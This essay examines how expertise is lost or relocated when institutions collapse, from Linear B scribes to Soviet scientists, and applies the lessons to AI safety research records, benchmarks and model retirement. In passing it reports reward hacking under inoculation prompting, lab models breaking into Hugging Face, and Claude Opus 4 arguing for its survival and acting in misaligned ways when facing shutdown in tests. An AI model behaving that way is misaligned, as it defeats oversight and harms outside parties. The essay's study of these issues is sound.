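Developers lack a good explanation for why some methods work, so they can't be sure which changes would stop them working. One example is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that reward hacking is allowed. A future model might generalize from that permission more broadly than its predecessors did, and reward hack on tasks where nobody had allowed it. An engineer could copy the prompt exactly and get a different result, as the Fogbank engineers did when they followed the old steps with cleaner material.

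Good notes on why each part of a training process exists would protect the parts whose purpose somebody knows. To protect the rest, a lab has to keep testing for the behaviour it wants to prevent, even after years without a finding, though these are the tests a busy team is most likely to drop.

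## What happens to knowledge when institutions collapse

NNSA and the Royal Navy still existed when their methods failed, so they could assign people to find out why. After an institution collapses, nobody has that job. Its knowledge can then be lost in stages. A patron stops paying or protecting specialists, and they move away or take up other work. Beginners stop learning because they have no teachers and no posts to train for. People stop copying the records, and eventually nobody can read the ones that are left.

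No single case documents every stage of the process. The ancient cases mostly show the end, and the evidence for them is thin. Modern cases show the beginning in much more detail, and they suggest that knowledge often moves elsewhere instead of disappearing.

### Linear B and the Mycenaean palaces

In the Bronze Age, palace officials in Mycenaean Greece and Crete kept accounts on clay tablets in a script called Linear B, which had about 87 signs for syllables and more than 100 for commodities. A thesis, *Aegean Bronze Age literacy and its consequences*, notes that almost all the tablets come from administrative buildings and that nobody displayed writing in public, although people in the Near East did at the time. Scribes apparently taught newcomers one at a time, as needed. Researchers have distinguished 45 writers at Pylos and 66 at Knossos by their handwriting, according to *Linear B*,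 a popular account by Tiny Epics History.

Many of the palaces burned down around 1200 BC, and Linear B disappeared with them. Greeks then seem to have lived without writing for about four centuries, until they adopted the alphabet. A few dozen scribes in each palace could perhaps have kept the script going indefinitely, since they had only a couple of hundred signs to teach. But the palace was their only employer, and hardly anyone else had a use for the script.

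There is good evidence of where people used the script, but poor evidence of how it ended. The *Nikos Samartzidis Collection*, an online exhibition, explains that scribes often reused their tablets, and that the surviving ones lasted because the palace fires baked them. No record describes the collapse. If someone kept accounts afterward in a building that never burned, the tablets would probably have crumbled. Still, when Greeks began writing again, they borrowed their letters from the Phoenicians, which suggests that nobody was left to teach the old script.

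No one could read the tablets again until 1952, when Michael Ventris, an English architect and self-taught linguist, deciphered them. It helped that they turned out to be written in an early form of Greek, a language people had never stopped speaking.

### Pottery and building in post-Roman Britain

Roman rule in Britain ended around 410. On OUPblog, the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins argues that several basic skills, including making pottery on a wheel and building in mortared stone or brick, vanished there during the fifth century and returned only centuries later. According to a Boston College notice of a book by the historian Robin Fleming, smelting, quarrying, plank-making, tanning and other trades also disappeared, and the loss of so many common skills is unique in British history.

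*The Fifth Century*, an archaeological survey, dates the decline in pottery production. Most centres were already winding down before 400, and there is very little evidence that anyone fired a kiln after about 410. By about 420 potters had given up even the slow wheel, a very simple machine.

Those dates are less certain than they look, because archaeologists date the pottery by the coins they find with it. According to the history site Brewminate, the imperial government stopped supplying Britain with coins in the decade after 400, and nobody knows how long people kept using the old ones. A pot found beside a coin from the 390s could be decades younger than the coin. Some archaeologists now identify more pottery as fifth-century and reject the idea of a sudden, total collapse.

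Scholars also disagree about particular towns. Excavators at Wroxeter, in western England, believed that town life continued there into the sixth or seventh century. Most scholars accepted this, but *Wroxeter and the end of Roman Britain* records that Ward-Perkins and others did not. It seems fairly certain that people in Britain stopped making wheel-thrown pottery, but when and why they stopped is much less certain.

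Potters probably abandoned the slow wheel because it no longer paid, since the wheel is too simple for difficulty to be the reason. A full-time potter needed many customers, money for them to pay with and a way to get the pots to them. Without those, a household could shape the few pots it needed by hand, and the potter's children had little reason to learn the trade. Mortared building needed a longer chain of quarrymen, lime burners and carters, plus a client rich enough to pay them all, and if any one of these trades failed, the others had no work.

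This explanation has gaps. Ward-Perkins allows that people may have given up mortared building partly because it belonged to a Roman style of display, so its disappearance may have been partly a choice rather than a loss. Fleming's list also includes horticulture, which a household could surely have kept up on its own. The causes probably varied by region, since *The Fifth Century* describes it as almost certain that the potteries at Crambeck in the north and in the New Forest in the south closed for different reasons.

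Britain eventually got these skills back because people on the Continent had kept them. Greeks could not relearn Linear B this way because no neighbouring people used it.

### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

On 7 April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which employed most German professors. By the end of 1934 the government had dismissed 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors, or 18 per cent. Those dismissed were on average seven years younger than the colleagues who stayed, and their recent papers accounted for 47 per cent of the citations to the work of all 224. Göttingen, one of the two leading departments, lost ten of its 17 professors, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

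In *Quality Matters* (2010), the economist Fabian Waldinger used this unevenness to measure how much good teachers matter. This is normally hard to measure because the best students choose the best departments. Using data on all 690 people who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938, he compared how students' results changed in departments that lost strong professors with how they changed elsewhere. The table shows the estimated benefit when the average quality of a department's professors, judged by citations, is one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher.

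| Student's result | Average for all students | Benefit of better professors |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any later citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects were large and lasted for whole careers. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated at once and could no longer supervise their students. Replacements took years to arrive, partly because state governments did not want to pay both a pension to the old professor and a salary to the new one.

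The scientists who stayed seem to have managed better. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) found no evidence that physicists, chemists or mathematicians became less productive when their departments lost colleagues, even outstanding ones. But in *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) found that losing 10 per cent of its human capital reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and that the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its physical capital to wartime bombing reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

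These results are consistent with each other if the damage came through the next generation. Waldinger traced the departments' decline to weaker appointments, and the doctoral students had worse careers. Counting only the remaining experts' output would have missed both effects. Similarly, if an AI safety team lost its best people, the remaining researchers might keep publishing at their usual rate while newcomers learned less.

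### Where the dismissed scientists went

Much of the expertise that German universities lost moved elsewhere. *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the lives of all academics of Jewish origin in Germany and finds that 94 per cent escaped the Holocaust, a higher share than among German Jews in general.

Former colleagues helped Jewish academics leave Nazi Germany. An academic with ten more ties to people who had emigrated by the start of 1935 was 5 percentage points more likely to have emigrated by 1939. People with many contacts may differ in other ways, so Becker and colleagues used the exemptions in the 1933 law that dismissed Jewish academics. The law at first exempted anyone who had held a post since 1914 or had fought at the front in the First World War, so the number of an academic's colleagues who had to leave early depended partly on those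 colleagues' ages and war records. Estimates based on this variation gave a similar effect.

One such tie was between the mathematicians Richard Courant and Fritz John. After leaving Göttingen in 1933, Courant found John a temporary post at Cambridge, then a permanent one in Kentucky, and later brought him to New York University. Such ties mattered most in the humanities and social sciences, where strangers find it harder to judge how good someone is from a publication list. Ties to recent colleagues were about twice as useful as older ones.

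Émigrés also changed the fields they joined. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) counted 93 chemists whom the Nazis dismissed from German and Austrian universities, 26 of whom later worked in the United States. Patents by American inventors rose by 31 per cent after 1933 in the émigrés' fields, compared with fields in which only other German chemists had patented. Using a second method, based on the fields that all dismissed chemists had worked in before 1933, they estimated a rise of 71 per cent. The estimates shrank when the researchers allowed for trends that had begun before the émigrés arrived, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

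American chemists already working in these fields did not become more productive. The rise in patenting came from new inventors, most of whom had never patented in any of the fields studied. This looks like a living tradition starting in a new place, although patents can't show how much the newcomers learned directly from the émigrés.

It could easily have gone worse, because American universities and companies often refused to hire Jews. The chemical company Du Pont rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. Older and less famous scholars had the most trouble finding posts. But within weeks of the law, William Beveridge, director of the London School of Economics, had set up a council to help dismissed academics find work abroad, and other organisations followed.

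### Soviet science after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, the government almost stopped paying its scientists, though nobody expelled them. It had run one of the world's largest research systems centrally. In *Science in the New Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the historian Loren Graham describes how Moscow funded basic research through block grants to institutes. Scientists therefore had no other funder at home.

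*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) reports that after the Soviet Union collapsed, some scientists earned as little as seven dollars a month and laboratories ran short of supplies. Between 1991 and 1993, the number of Russian researchers fell by 35 per cent in higher education, 31 per cent in industry and 6.5 per cent in the Academy of Sciences, which did most of the basic research. Many leading scientists emigrated, and thousands of others left science altogether (Dezhina and Graham, 2002). Those who left science were probably the greater loss for the survival of knowledge, since émigrés could still do research and teach.

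Even small grants helped keep research going. In 1993 a foundation set up by the financier George Soros gave $500, about a year's salary, to any active scientist with three papers in good journals since 1988. Ganguli compared scientists whose earliest qualifying paper came out in 1988 with similar scientists who just missed the cut-off because theirs came out in 1987. She estimated that a grant led to 1.9 extra papers between 1994 and 1997. Those who just missed the cut-off averaged 1.7 papers over the same period. The grants also kept people in science, especially outside Moscow, where they had fewer alternatives.

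The estimate is scaled up from a raw difference of only about 0.4 papers at the cut-off, because being eligible raised a scientist's chance of having received a grant by just 15 percentage points. But in the published version, Ganguli (2017) again found that publications more than doubled for scientists near the cut-off. The individual grants went to over 28,000 recipients and cost a little more than $14 million in total. They worked so well partly because the scientists still had their skills and had almost no other income. Ten years later, many of them would probably have been out of practice or in other jobs.

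Mathematicians are the easiest group to track abroad. More than 1,000 left the Soviet Union, nearly 10 per cent of its total, and about 300 of them went to the United States, Time reported. They brought knowledge that was much scarcer there, because Soviet and American mathematicians had worked in near isolation from each other for decades. In the late 1980s, the ratio of Soviet to American papers was 1.4 in integral equations but only 0.06 in statistics.

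The effect was less positive in American mathematics than in chemistry. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), found that Americans who worked on the same subjects as the Soviet émigrés published less afterwards, and that some moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for this, but total output did not clearly grow. The émigrés' students did better than other students at the same universities, but students of the Americans who faced this competition did worse, and their total losses were larger than the gains of the émigrés' students.

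Moser and colleagues suggest that the number of mathematics posts and journal pages was fixed in the short run. If so, émigrés can preserve a body of knowledge by taking jobs from people who know something else. The departures had mixed effects on mathematicians who stayed behind. A later study by Borjas and Doran, *Which Peers Matter*, found strong effects of competition between people working on the same ideas, and evidence that high-quality researchers helped their direct collaborators.

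### When leading scientists die

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examines what happens when experts die rather than emigrate, so their knowledge cannot move with them. It studies the collaborators of 112 eminent academic scientists who died early and unexpectedly, and so could not plan a handover. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent on average and did not recover.

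Azoulay's team later studied the subfields of 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, before they had retired or moved into administration. According to PBS's *Does science advance one funeral at a time*, their collaborators published about 40 per cent fewer articles in those subfields. The drop is much bigger than 5 to 8 per cent because it excludes the collaborators' work on other subjects. More of it seems to come from collaborators changing subject than from their stopping work.

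Meanwhile, people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8 per cent more in the subfield, which fully made up for the decline within five years. Their articles were unusually likely to become highly cited. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the subfields grew by around 7 per cent overall and the outsiders brought new ideas, though Azoulay told the association, "It's not a revolution".

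These results suggest that a field doesn't always suffer when it loses its best people. An eminent scientist and loyal collaborators can keep newcomers out, so if one approach dominates AI safety, the field might also benefit from losing some of its leaders. But article and citation counts measure a subfield's productivity, not whether anyone still knows what the dead scientist knew. The newcomers often came from other subjects with their own methods, and they could easily have built something better without anyone keeping the old group's unwritten knowledge of which experiments had failed.

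After the scientists died, their universities and journals carried on, and funders kept paying for life science. Newcomers could not have taken over in the same way if that funding had ended too.

### Why some knowledge moves and some disappears

Whether a collapse destroys knowledge or moves it elsewhere seems to depend first on whether other centres survive. They have to be independent as well as numerous. Mycenaean Greece had several palaces with scribes, but many of the palaces fell around the same time. German mathematicians could go to universities in countries the Nazis did not control. AI safety researchers work in many organisations, so the closure of one team need not destroy what its members know. A sharp fall in investment across the AI industry would be more dangerous, because many of these organisations might cut back together.

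For knowledge to outlast an institution, its people also have to be free to leave and to use what they know elsewhere. Soviet censors opened letters that mathematicians sent abroad, and mathematicians needed special permission to publish outside the country, so for decades much of what they knew stayed there. Confidentiality agreements are far milder, but they can prevent researchers from telling new colleagues which methods failed at a previous employer.

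Finally, somebody has to employ these experts, and this was the scribes' biggest problem. A researcher who mainly knows how to run one company's internal tools is in a similar position, while one who can judge evaluations in general has more places to go. Even then, a new employer may not recognise the skill, because unpublished judgement is hard for a stranger to assess. Safety researchers might therefore depend on former colleagues to vouch for them, as humanities scholars did in the 1930s.

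Relocation also does little to help the place people leave. Courant founded a renowned mathematical institute in New York, but students in Göttingen had to manage without him. If every safety researcher at a frontier lab found a good job elsewhere, the field might lose very little, but the lab would be training models without them.

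## What the written and stored record holds, and how it fails

When safety researchers leave a lab, their successors have to work from whatever the departing researchers wrote down or stored. For the field as a whole, this record includes papers, forum posts, system cards, courses, datasets, evaluation code and the models themselves. It is growing fast, but labs leave important things out of it, and parts of it become unusable within months.

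### What researchers have written down

Conference papers are the easiest part of the record to count. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classed 2,328 as AI safety papers. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3 per cent in 2026 (999 papers, with one of the three conferences still to come).

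The total is approximate because the boundary with neighbouring subjects such as fairness is unclear. The team counted 657 papers on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, but only nine on control and five on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study the fault. The team left out reports, blog posts and preprints (papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review), and much safety research appears only there. A library that kept only the conference proceedings would therefore have many papers on interpretability and almost nothing on control.

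Newcomers write a good part of this record. MATS, a training programme that pairs them with experienced mentors, led 48 of the papers, more than any other organisation the team tracked. The papers record the results but probably little of the mentors' advice.

### What the frontier labs publish

Google DeepMind researchers wrote or co-wrote 107 of these papers, OpenAI researchers 74 and Anthropic researchers 51. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) looks at what the labs had put on their own websites by the end of 2025: 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers in DeepMind's index. A language model judged from each title whether the work concerned safety. The share it judged to be about safety rose at OpenAI and, slightly, at DeepMind, but fell steadily at Anthropic.

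These trends are weak evidence of how much the labs share. Anthropic may have written more about its products. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *How much of AI labs' research is safety?* pointed out that labs publish little of their work on frontier models, but DeepMind can freely publish its research in other sciences, so safety looks like a small share of its output. In July 2026 Anthropic still received the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, partly because it was relatively transparent.

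There is more direct evidence that labs have become selective about what they publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Researchers now needed several approvals, and some papers had to wait six months (*Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). DeepMind had also reportedly held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News, *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*).

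A former OpenAI employee gave a similar account in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. He remembered an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked drafts mainly for how they would look. Researchers avoided some projects because they did not expect permission to publish the results.

Most of these people spoke anonymously, and nobody has published a count of the papers that labs blocked. But if they are right, unfavourable results are the most likely to go missing, including many records of failure that a later team would want.

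Training details are also scarce. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. Safety evaluations may be published late or not at all. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over its delayed safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Researchers identified 13 AI agents with "frontier levels" of autonomy, but developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four (University of Cambridge, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*).

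A lab can keep an internal incident quiet more easily than a product's faults, unless the law requires it to report. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face was the first to announce an attack. OpenAI disclosed days later that its models were responsible, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI might well have disclosed the incident even if Hugging Face had not. But if an incident harms nobody outside the lab, there is no outside victim to announce it.

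Failed attempts are probably recorded least. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, describe researchers who train a model several times and report only the best version. This practice may explain some results that nobody else can reproduce. A later team that reads such a paper will not learn how often the method failed.

### Publishing outside journals

Many safety researchers post their findings on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, and never submit them to a journal or conference, mainly because posting is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science is also often poor, because overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. A good forum post can get detailed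 comments almost at once.

Critics answer that the comments come from a small community whose members share funders, offices and assumptions. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy. The first reason may be fair if the aim is quick progress, but it is a bad one for preserving knowledge, because the people who will need that knowledge in ten years are not among those colleagues.

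Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability often "reinvent" existing methods. If that is true, the newcomers did not read older papers that had survived and were available to anyone. Academics who never visit the forums would likewise miss anything recorded only there.

The venue probably matters less to someone trying to recover a method later than whether the author wrote for readers they didn't know. Conference authors have to satisfy reviewers from outside their circle, which pushes them to explain more. Forum authors can report failed experiments that a conference would probably reject.

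### Missing links and broken code

*Shoulders of Giants* (2024) checked every link in 430 papers on language technology whose authors had promised to release data, code, a model or a tool. It counted a failure if the paper gave no link, the link was dead, or the promised item was not there. A considerable share of the promised datasets failed this check. Code did better, and most of its links still worked. GitHub, a code-hosting site, was the most common host for both data and code, so much of this material depends on one company's service.

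Indexes can disappear too. Papers with Code, a website that matched papers to their code, shut down in July 2025, although its data is still public, according to Coursera. In *Reviving Papers with Code*, nielz_r, an engineer at Hugging Face, described rebuilding it with AI agents that read the papers. For the time being he was the only person checking the agents' results, so the new version could stop if he changed jobs.

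Research code in general depends on a few widely used projects. Hicsonmez and colleagues looked at which earlier projects researchers credited in their code and found that the most popular fifth received 81.5 per cent of the credits. Trouble at one of the popular projects would therefore affect many others, though this figure does not measure how many people maintain each project.

The best measurements of broken code in AI safety come from *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The study examined all 31 benchmarks its authors could find from November 2022 to November 2024 on three problems: jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and hallucination. Two doctoral researchers separately tried to run each benchmark's code on a powerful server, following its authors' instructions, and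 gave up if it still did not work after four hours. When their results differed, the study counted the better one.

Only 39 per cent of the benchmarks ran without changes, and 16 per cent had flawless installation instructions. Newer benchmarks were no better than older ones. The four benchmarks with no public code seem to have been counted as failures to run, and excluding them would raise the 39 per cent to about 44 per cent.

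Research code often fails to run because it relies on other people's software, which keeps changing. Some benchmarks used OpenAI's Python library without specifying a version, and their code stopped running when OpenAI released version 1.0, which worked differently. Each later user had to repair the code in their own way, so two teams that report scores on the same benchmark may have run slightly different tests. Researchers can prevent much of this by listing the exact version of all the software they used. Chu and colleagues tried each benchmark at only one point in time, so they could not tell code that had stopped working from code that had never worked on anyone else's computer.

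Listing versions doesn't help when the lab changes its own service. Researchers often set a model's "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary, to zero so that a test is easier to repeat. Anthropic's latest interface for programmers rejects any request that includes this setting, according to the December 2026 version of its *Model deprecations* page. Deleting one line of code fixes the error, but the test then runs under different conditions. OpenAI scheduled its online evaluation tools to close on 30 November 2026 and advised customers to move to another product.

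### Rebuilding a method from its paper

If the code is missing, a researcher may have to rebuild the method from the paper's text. Edward Raff tried this with 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the authors' code, and counted an attempt as successful if at least 75 per cent of the paper's claims held up. He succeeded with 63.5 per cent of the papers, and with 85 per cent when the original authors helped, according to Hicsonmez and colleagues.

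Machine-learning papers seem to do much better than the cancer biology papers, none of which was detailed enough on its own. The gap between 63.5 and 85 per cent gives a rough idea of what a field loses when researchers can no longer reach a paper's authors. It may exaggerate the loss, because authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers. Clear writing, with implementation details and an informative outline of the algorithm, best predicted success. That is encouraging, since it suggests that much of the missing knowledge was explicit and authors could have included it.

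Code is becoming harder to get, however. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five conferences they studied, in most cases after years of growth. They don't report safety papers separately. *Paper2Code* (2025) reports that only 19.5 per cent of papers at three major conferences in 2024 had official code. That figure is surely too low, because it counts only papers with a GitHub link in the abstract.

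Researchers who don't release their code often say that they had no time to tidy it, that the person who wrote it has left, or that their company wants to keep it secret. Even public code may differ from what the paper describes. AI systems can now rebuild some methods from a paper's text alone, which may make missing code less of a problem.

In safety research, benchmarks seem to survive better than methods. Chu and colleagues found public code for 87 per cent of the benchmark papers but only 44 per cent of other papers on the same three problems.

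### When a lab withdraws the model

A safety finding is usually about a particular model, and most outsiders can use a frontier model only through its developer's interface. Once the developer switches the model off, those outsiders can't repeat the experiment, even with perfect code.

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured how soon developers retire the models named in medical research papers. Medical researchers use many of the same models as AI safety researchers. In 42 per cent of the 8,931 cases where a paper's abstract named a specific model, the developer had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. In cases with a retirement date, the typical gap between publication and retirement was 538 days.

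The 42 per cent figure is already out of date. When Wolfrath and colleagues did their count, OpenAI had not set a retirement date for GPT-4o, the second most cited model. It has since chosen 14 January 2027, which will raise the share. Wolfrath and colleagues also used GPT-4o to read the abstracts, so part of their study may soon be hard to repeat.

Some models disappear much faster. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested eight models through a commercial service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. A ninth model had never returned an answer. Sarkar later suspected that his software had timed out too soon, but by then the service had retired that model too, so he could not check. All of these were open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Someone with enough hardware could still run them, though not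 through the same service.

The labs differ in how much notice they give before retiring a model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. It retired Claude Opus 4 in June 2026 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, about 14 months after release. OpenAI promises six months for most models, three for specialised versions and sometimes only two weeks for previews, but it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It will shut down o3 and GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep using a model after shutdown.

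When a developer retires a model, customers also lose the versions they have fine-tuned. These can include model organisms for safety research, since fine-tuning is one way for outsiders to make them. From 6 January 2027, outsiders will also be unable to make replacements on OpenAI's self-service platform, because even existing customers will no longer be able to start new training jobs there.

A request to a retired Claude model fails with an error message, so a researcher who reruns an old test learns at once that the model is gone. But when Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash in October 2026, it began redirecting requests for the old model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A researcher could rerun an old experiment, get plausible results and not realise that they came from a different model. Developers can also change a model without changing its name. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*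 (2025) therefore recommends that studies of proprietary models include at least one open model for comparison.

### Keeping the weights

A lab can retire a model and still keep its weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would write a report on each retired model, including an interview with the model about its development and use. OpenAI's retirement policy covers notice periods and replacements, but not whether the company keeps the weights.

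Anthropic called this a small, low-cost first step, and it prevents the one loss that nobody could reverse. But the promise lasts only as long as the company, so it would lapse in the kind of collapse in which Greece lost its Linear B scribes. It also does not clearly cover models that researchers build for a single experiment, such as model organisms.

A company can also keep a model's weights without letting outsiders use them. Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access for ongoing and comparative studies, and it hopes to make past models public again at some point. It has done this for one model, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to programmers on request. It chose Opus 3 partly because researchers and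 users were especially fond of it. It did not promise to do the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number.

Anthropic's staff can still run experiments on most retired Claude models that outsiders cannot run. The knowledge survives, but it is proprietary, so nobody outside the company can check it.

Old weights also need software that can run them. On LessWrong, readers of *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* discussed whether Anthropic should restart its old models occasionally. One expected this to cost nearly as much as running them continuously. Another thought it would take very little computing power, but might cost more if the software the models depend on was difficult to install. The broken benchmarks suggest that installation difficulty is a real concern. Anthropic would learn from an occasional restart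 whether its staff could still run a model, which it can't learn from having the files.

### Whether old results go out of date

Some of these losses may not matter much, because frontier labs replace their models so often that a finding about last year's model may soon describe one nobody uses. David and Brachet made a similar point about staff turnover.

Project Fetch shows how quickly a recorded result can become outdated. Anthropic tested whether Claude could help its employees with difficult robotics tasks. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 did all the tasks that the participants had completed, without human help and about 20 times faster than the fastest human team. Anyone still relying on the first result would badly overestimate how much robotics work needs a person. But Anthropic still needed the old times as a baseline to work out how much faster the new model was.

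Another of Anthropic's results has lasted better. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced being taken offline. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when it had no ethical options, it did things that Anthropic considered misaligned. In November 2025 the company cited this behavior as one reason for its commitments on retired models. Opus 4 has since been replaced, but the commitments remain, and Anthropic still lists safety risks among the drawbacks of retiring a model.

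A policy can stay in place after the evidence for it is out of date, so this does not prove that newer models would behave the same way. The result for Opus 4 matters less each year. The finding is useful mainly because it tells researchers what to look for, and they can test every new model with similar scenarios.

The obsolescence argument is therefore fairly convincing for scores and model-specific instructions, but much weaker for the ways models can fail, the tests that reveal those failures, and the reasons for safeguards, because these may also apply to future models. If newcomers to interpretability really are reinventing older methods, that is further evidence against the argument, since people rarely reinvent methods that are no longer useful.

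Other researchers have most reason to check the results that stay relevant. Critics quoted by Transformer warn that researchers who worry about rogue AI may read too much into this kind of behaviour. Until June 2026, a sceptic could have rewritten the scenarios and tried them on Opus 4 to see whether the wording had caused the result. Only Anthropic can now arrange that test, unless another company's platform still offers the model.

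## What leaves when AI safety teams and institutes break up

When researchers leave a lab, it keeps their documents, code and whatever their remaining colleagues learned from them. The rest of their knowledge goes to another employer or falls out of use. This loss matters less if many other people know the same things.

### How many people work on AI safety

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a forum post that adds up the staff of known organisations, estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents were working on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

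These figures are probably too low. *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page that draws on the same count, notes that the count covers organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. The careers charity 80,000 Hours puts the number of people working on major AI risks at "several thousand" by including more researchers at large labs and universities. An engineer who maintains a monitoring system in a product team may know a lot about catching misbehaviour without appearing in the lower count.

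The wiki's 600 technical researchers work at 68 organisations, an average of about nine each. A few labs employ far more than that, so many of the others must be tiny. Even inside a big lab, the group that knows a particular subject can be small. OpenAI's best-known safety team had about 20 members in late 2023. If the two or three people who understand a method share an office and a manager, one reorganisation can affect all of them.

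There is little good evidence on how long people stay. The wiki gives the median experience in the field as two to five years, a range so wide that it looks like a rough guess. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years, wrote that he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". OpenAI has hired so quickly that this could be true even if few people had left.

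Nobody seems to have counted the experienced mentors in AI safety. Some AI safety employers receive hundreds of applications for one post and still leave posts open for months, which suggests that willing newcomers are much easier to find than people employers trust to work unsupervised. The field's growth alone would produce a shortage of mentors.

### How growth dilutes experience

If 20 per cent of a field of 1,000 people left every year and employers hired just enough newcomers to replace them, 512 of the original 1,000 would remain after three years (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). Only those 512 people, 51 per cent of the field, would have at least three years' experience.

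Now suppose that the same share leaves but the field grows by 30 per cent a year. After three years the same 512 people remain, but the field has 2,197 members, so the experienced share is only 23 per cent. If x is the share who leave each year and g is the growth rate, the general formula is:

Share with at least three years' experience = ((1 − x) / (1 + g))³

The table keeps x at 20 per cent. The wiki's growth rate for technical AI safety is 21 per cent a year. The forum post's totals for the whole field, 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, imply growth of about 40 per cent a year.

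| Growth per year | Share with at least three years' experience | Newcomers in the past year for every 100 experienced people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51% | 39 |
| 21% | 29% | 117 |
| 30% | 23% | 165 |
| 40% | 19% | 230 |

In this example, growth reduces the time experienced people have for each newcomer, though it does not remove any of those people. There are about 2.6 experienced colleagues per newcomer in the field of constant size, compared with 0.6 in the field growing by 30 per cent. Henrich's model leaves out this effect.

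Halving growth to 15 per cent raises the experienced share from 23 to 34 per cent, and halving departures to 10 per cent raises it almost as much, to 33 per cent. But with fewer departures the field has 729 experienced people after three years, while with slower hiring alone it still has 512. A field that needs more teachers should therefore try to keep the ones it has before it turns newcomers away.

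The calculation assumes that newcomers have no relevant experience, which is too pessimistic because some have spent decades in software, security or government. It also assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave. The experienced share will be higher than the table shows if most of those who leave are beginners who try the field for a year, and lower if companies mainly poach senior people for other work. The 20 per cent exit rate is invented, because nobody has published a reliable one for the field.

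A rougher check doesn't need the exit rate. If there were 300 technical researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025, at most half of those in 2025 could have had three years' experience in the field, even if nobody had left. The same calculation for the whole field gives at most 36 per cent. These limits still depend on the forum post's counts, and some of the apparent growth may come from including organisations that the 2022 estimate missed.

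A single lab can become much less experienced than the field around it, because it also loses people to competitors.

### The Superalignment team

Showing that knowledge was lost when someone resigned requires evidence beyond the resignation itself, such as an evaluation that nobody can run any more or a team repeating a mistake its predecessors had already diagnosed. Outsiders rarely see such evidence, so readers of most reports on departures from AI labs have to infer the loss.

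OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. *OpenAI exodus*, a 2024 commentary, puts the team at about 20 people, based on an interview with Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever. Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

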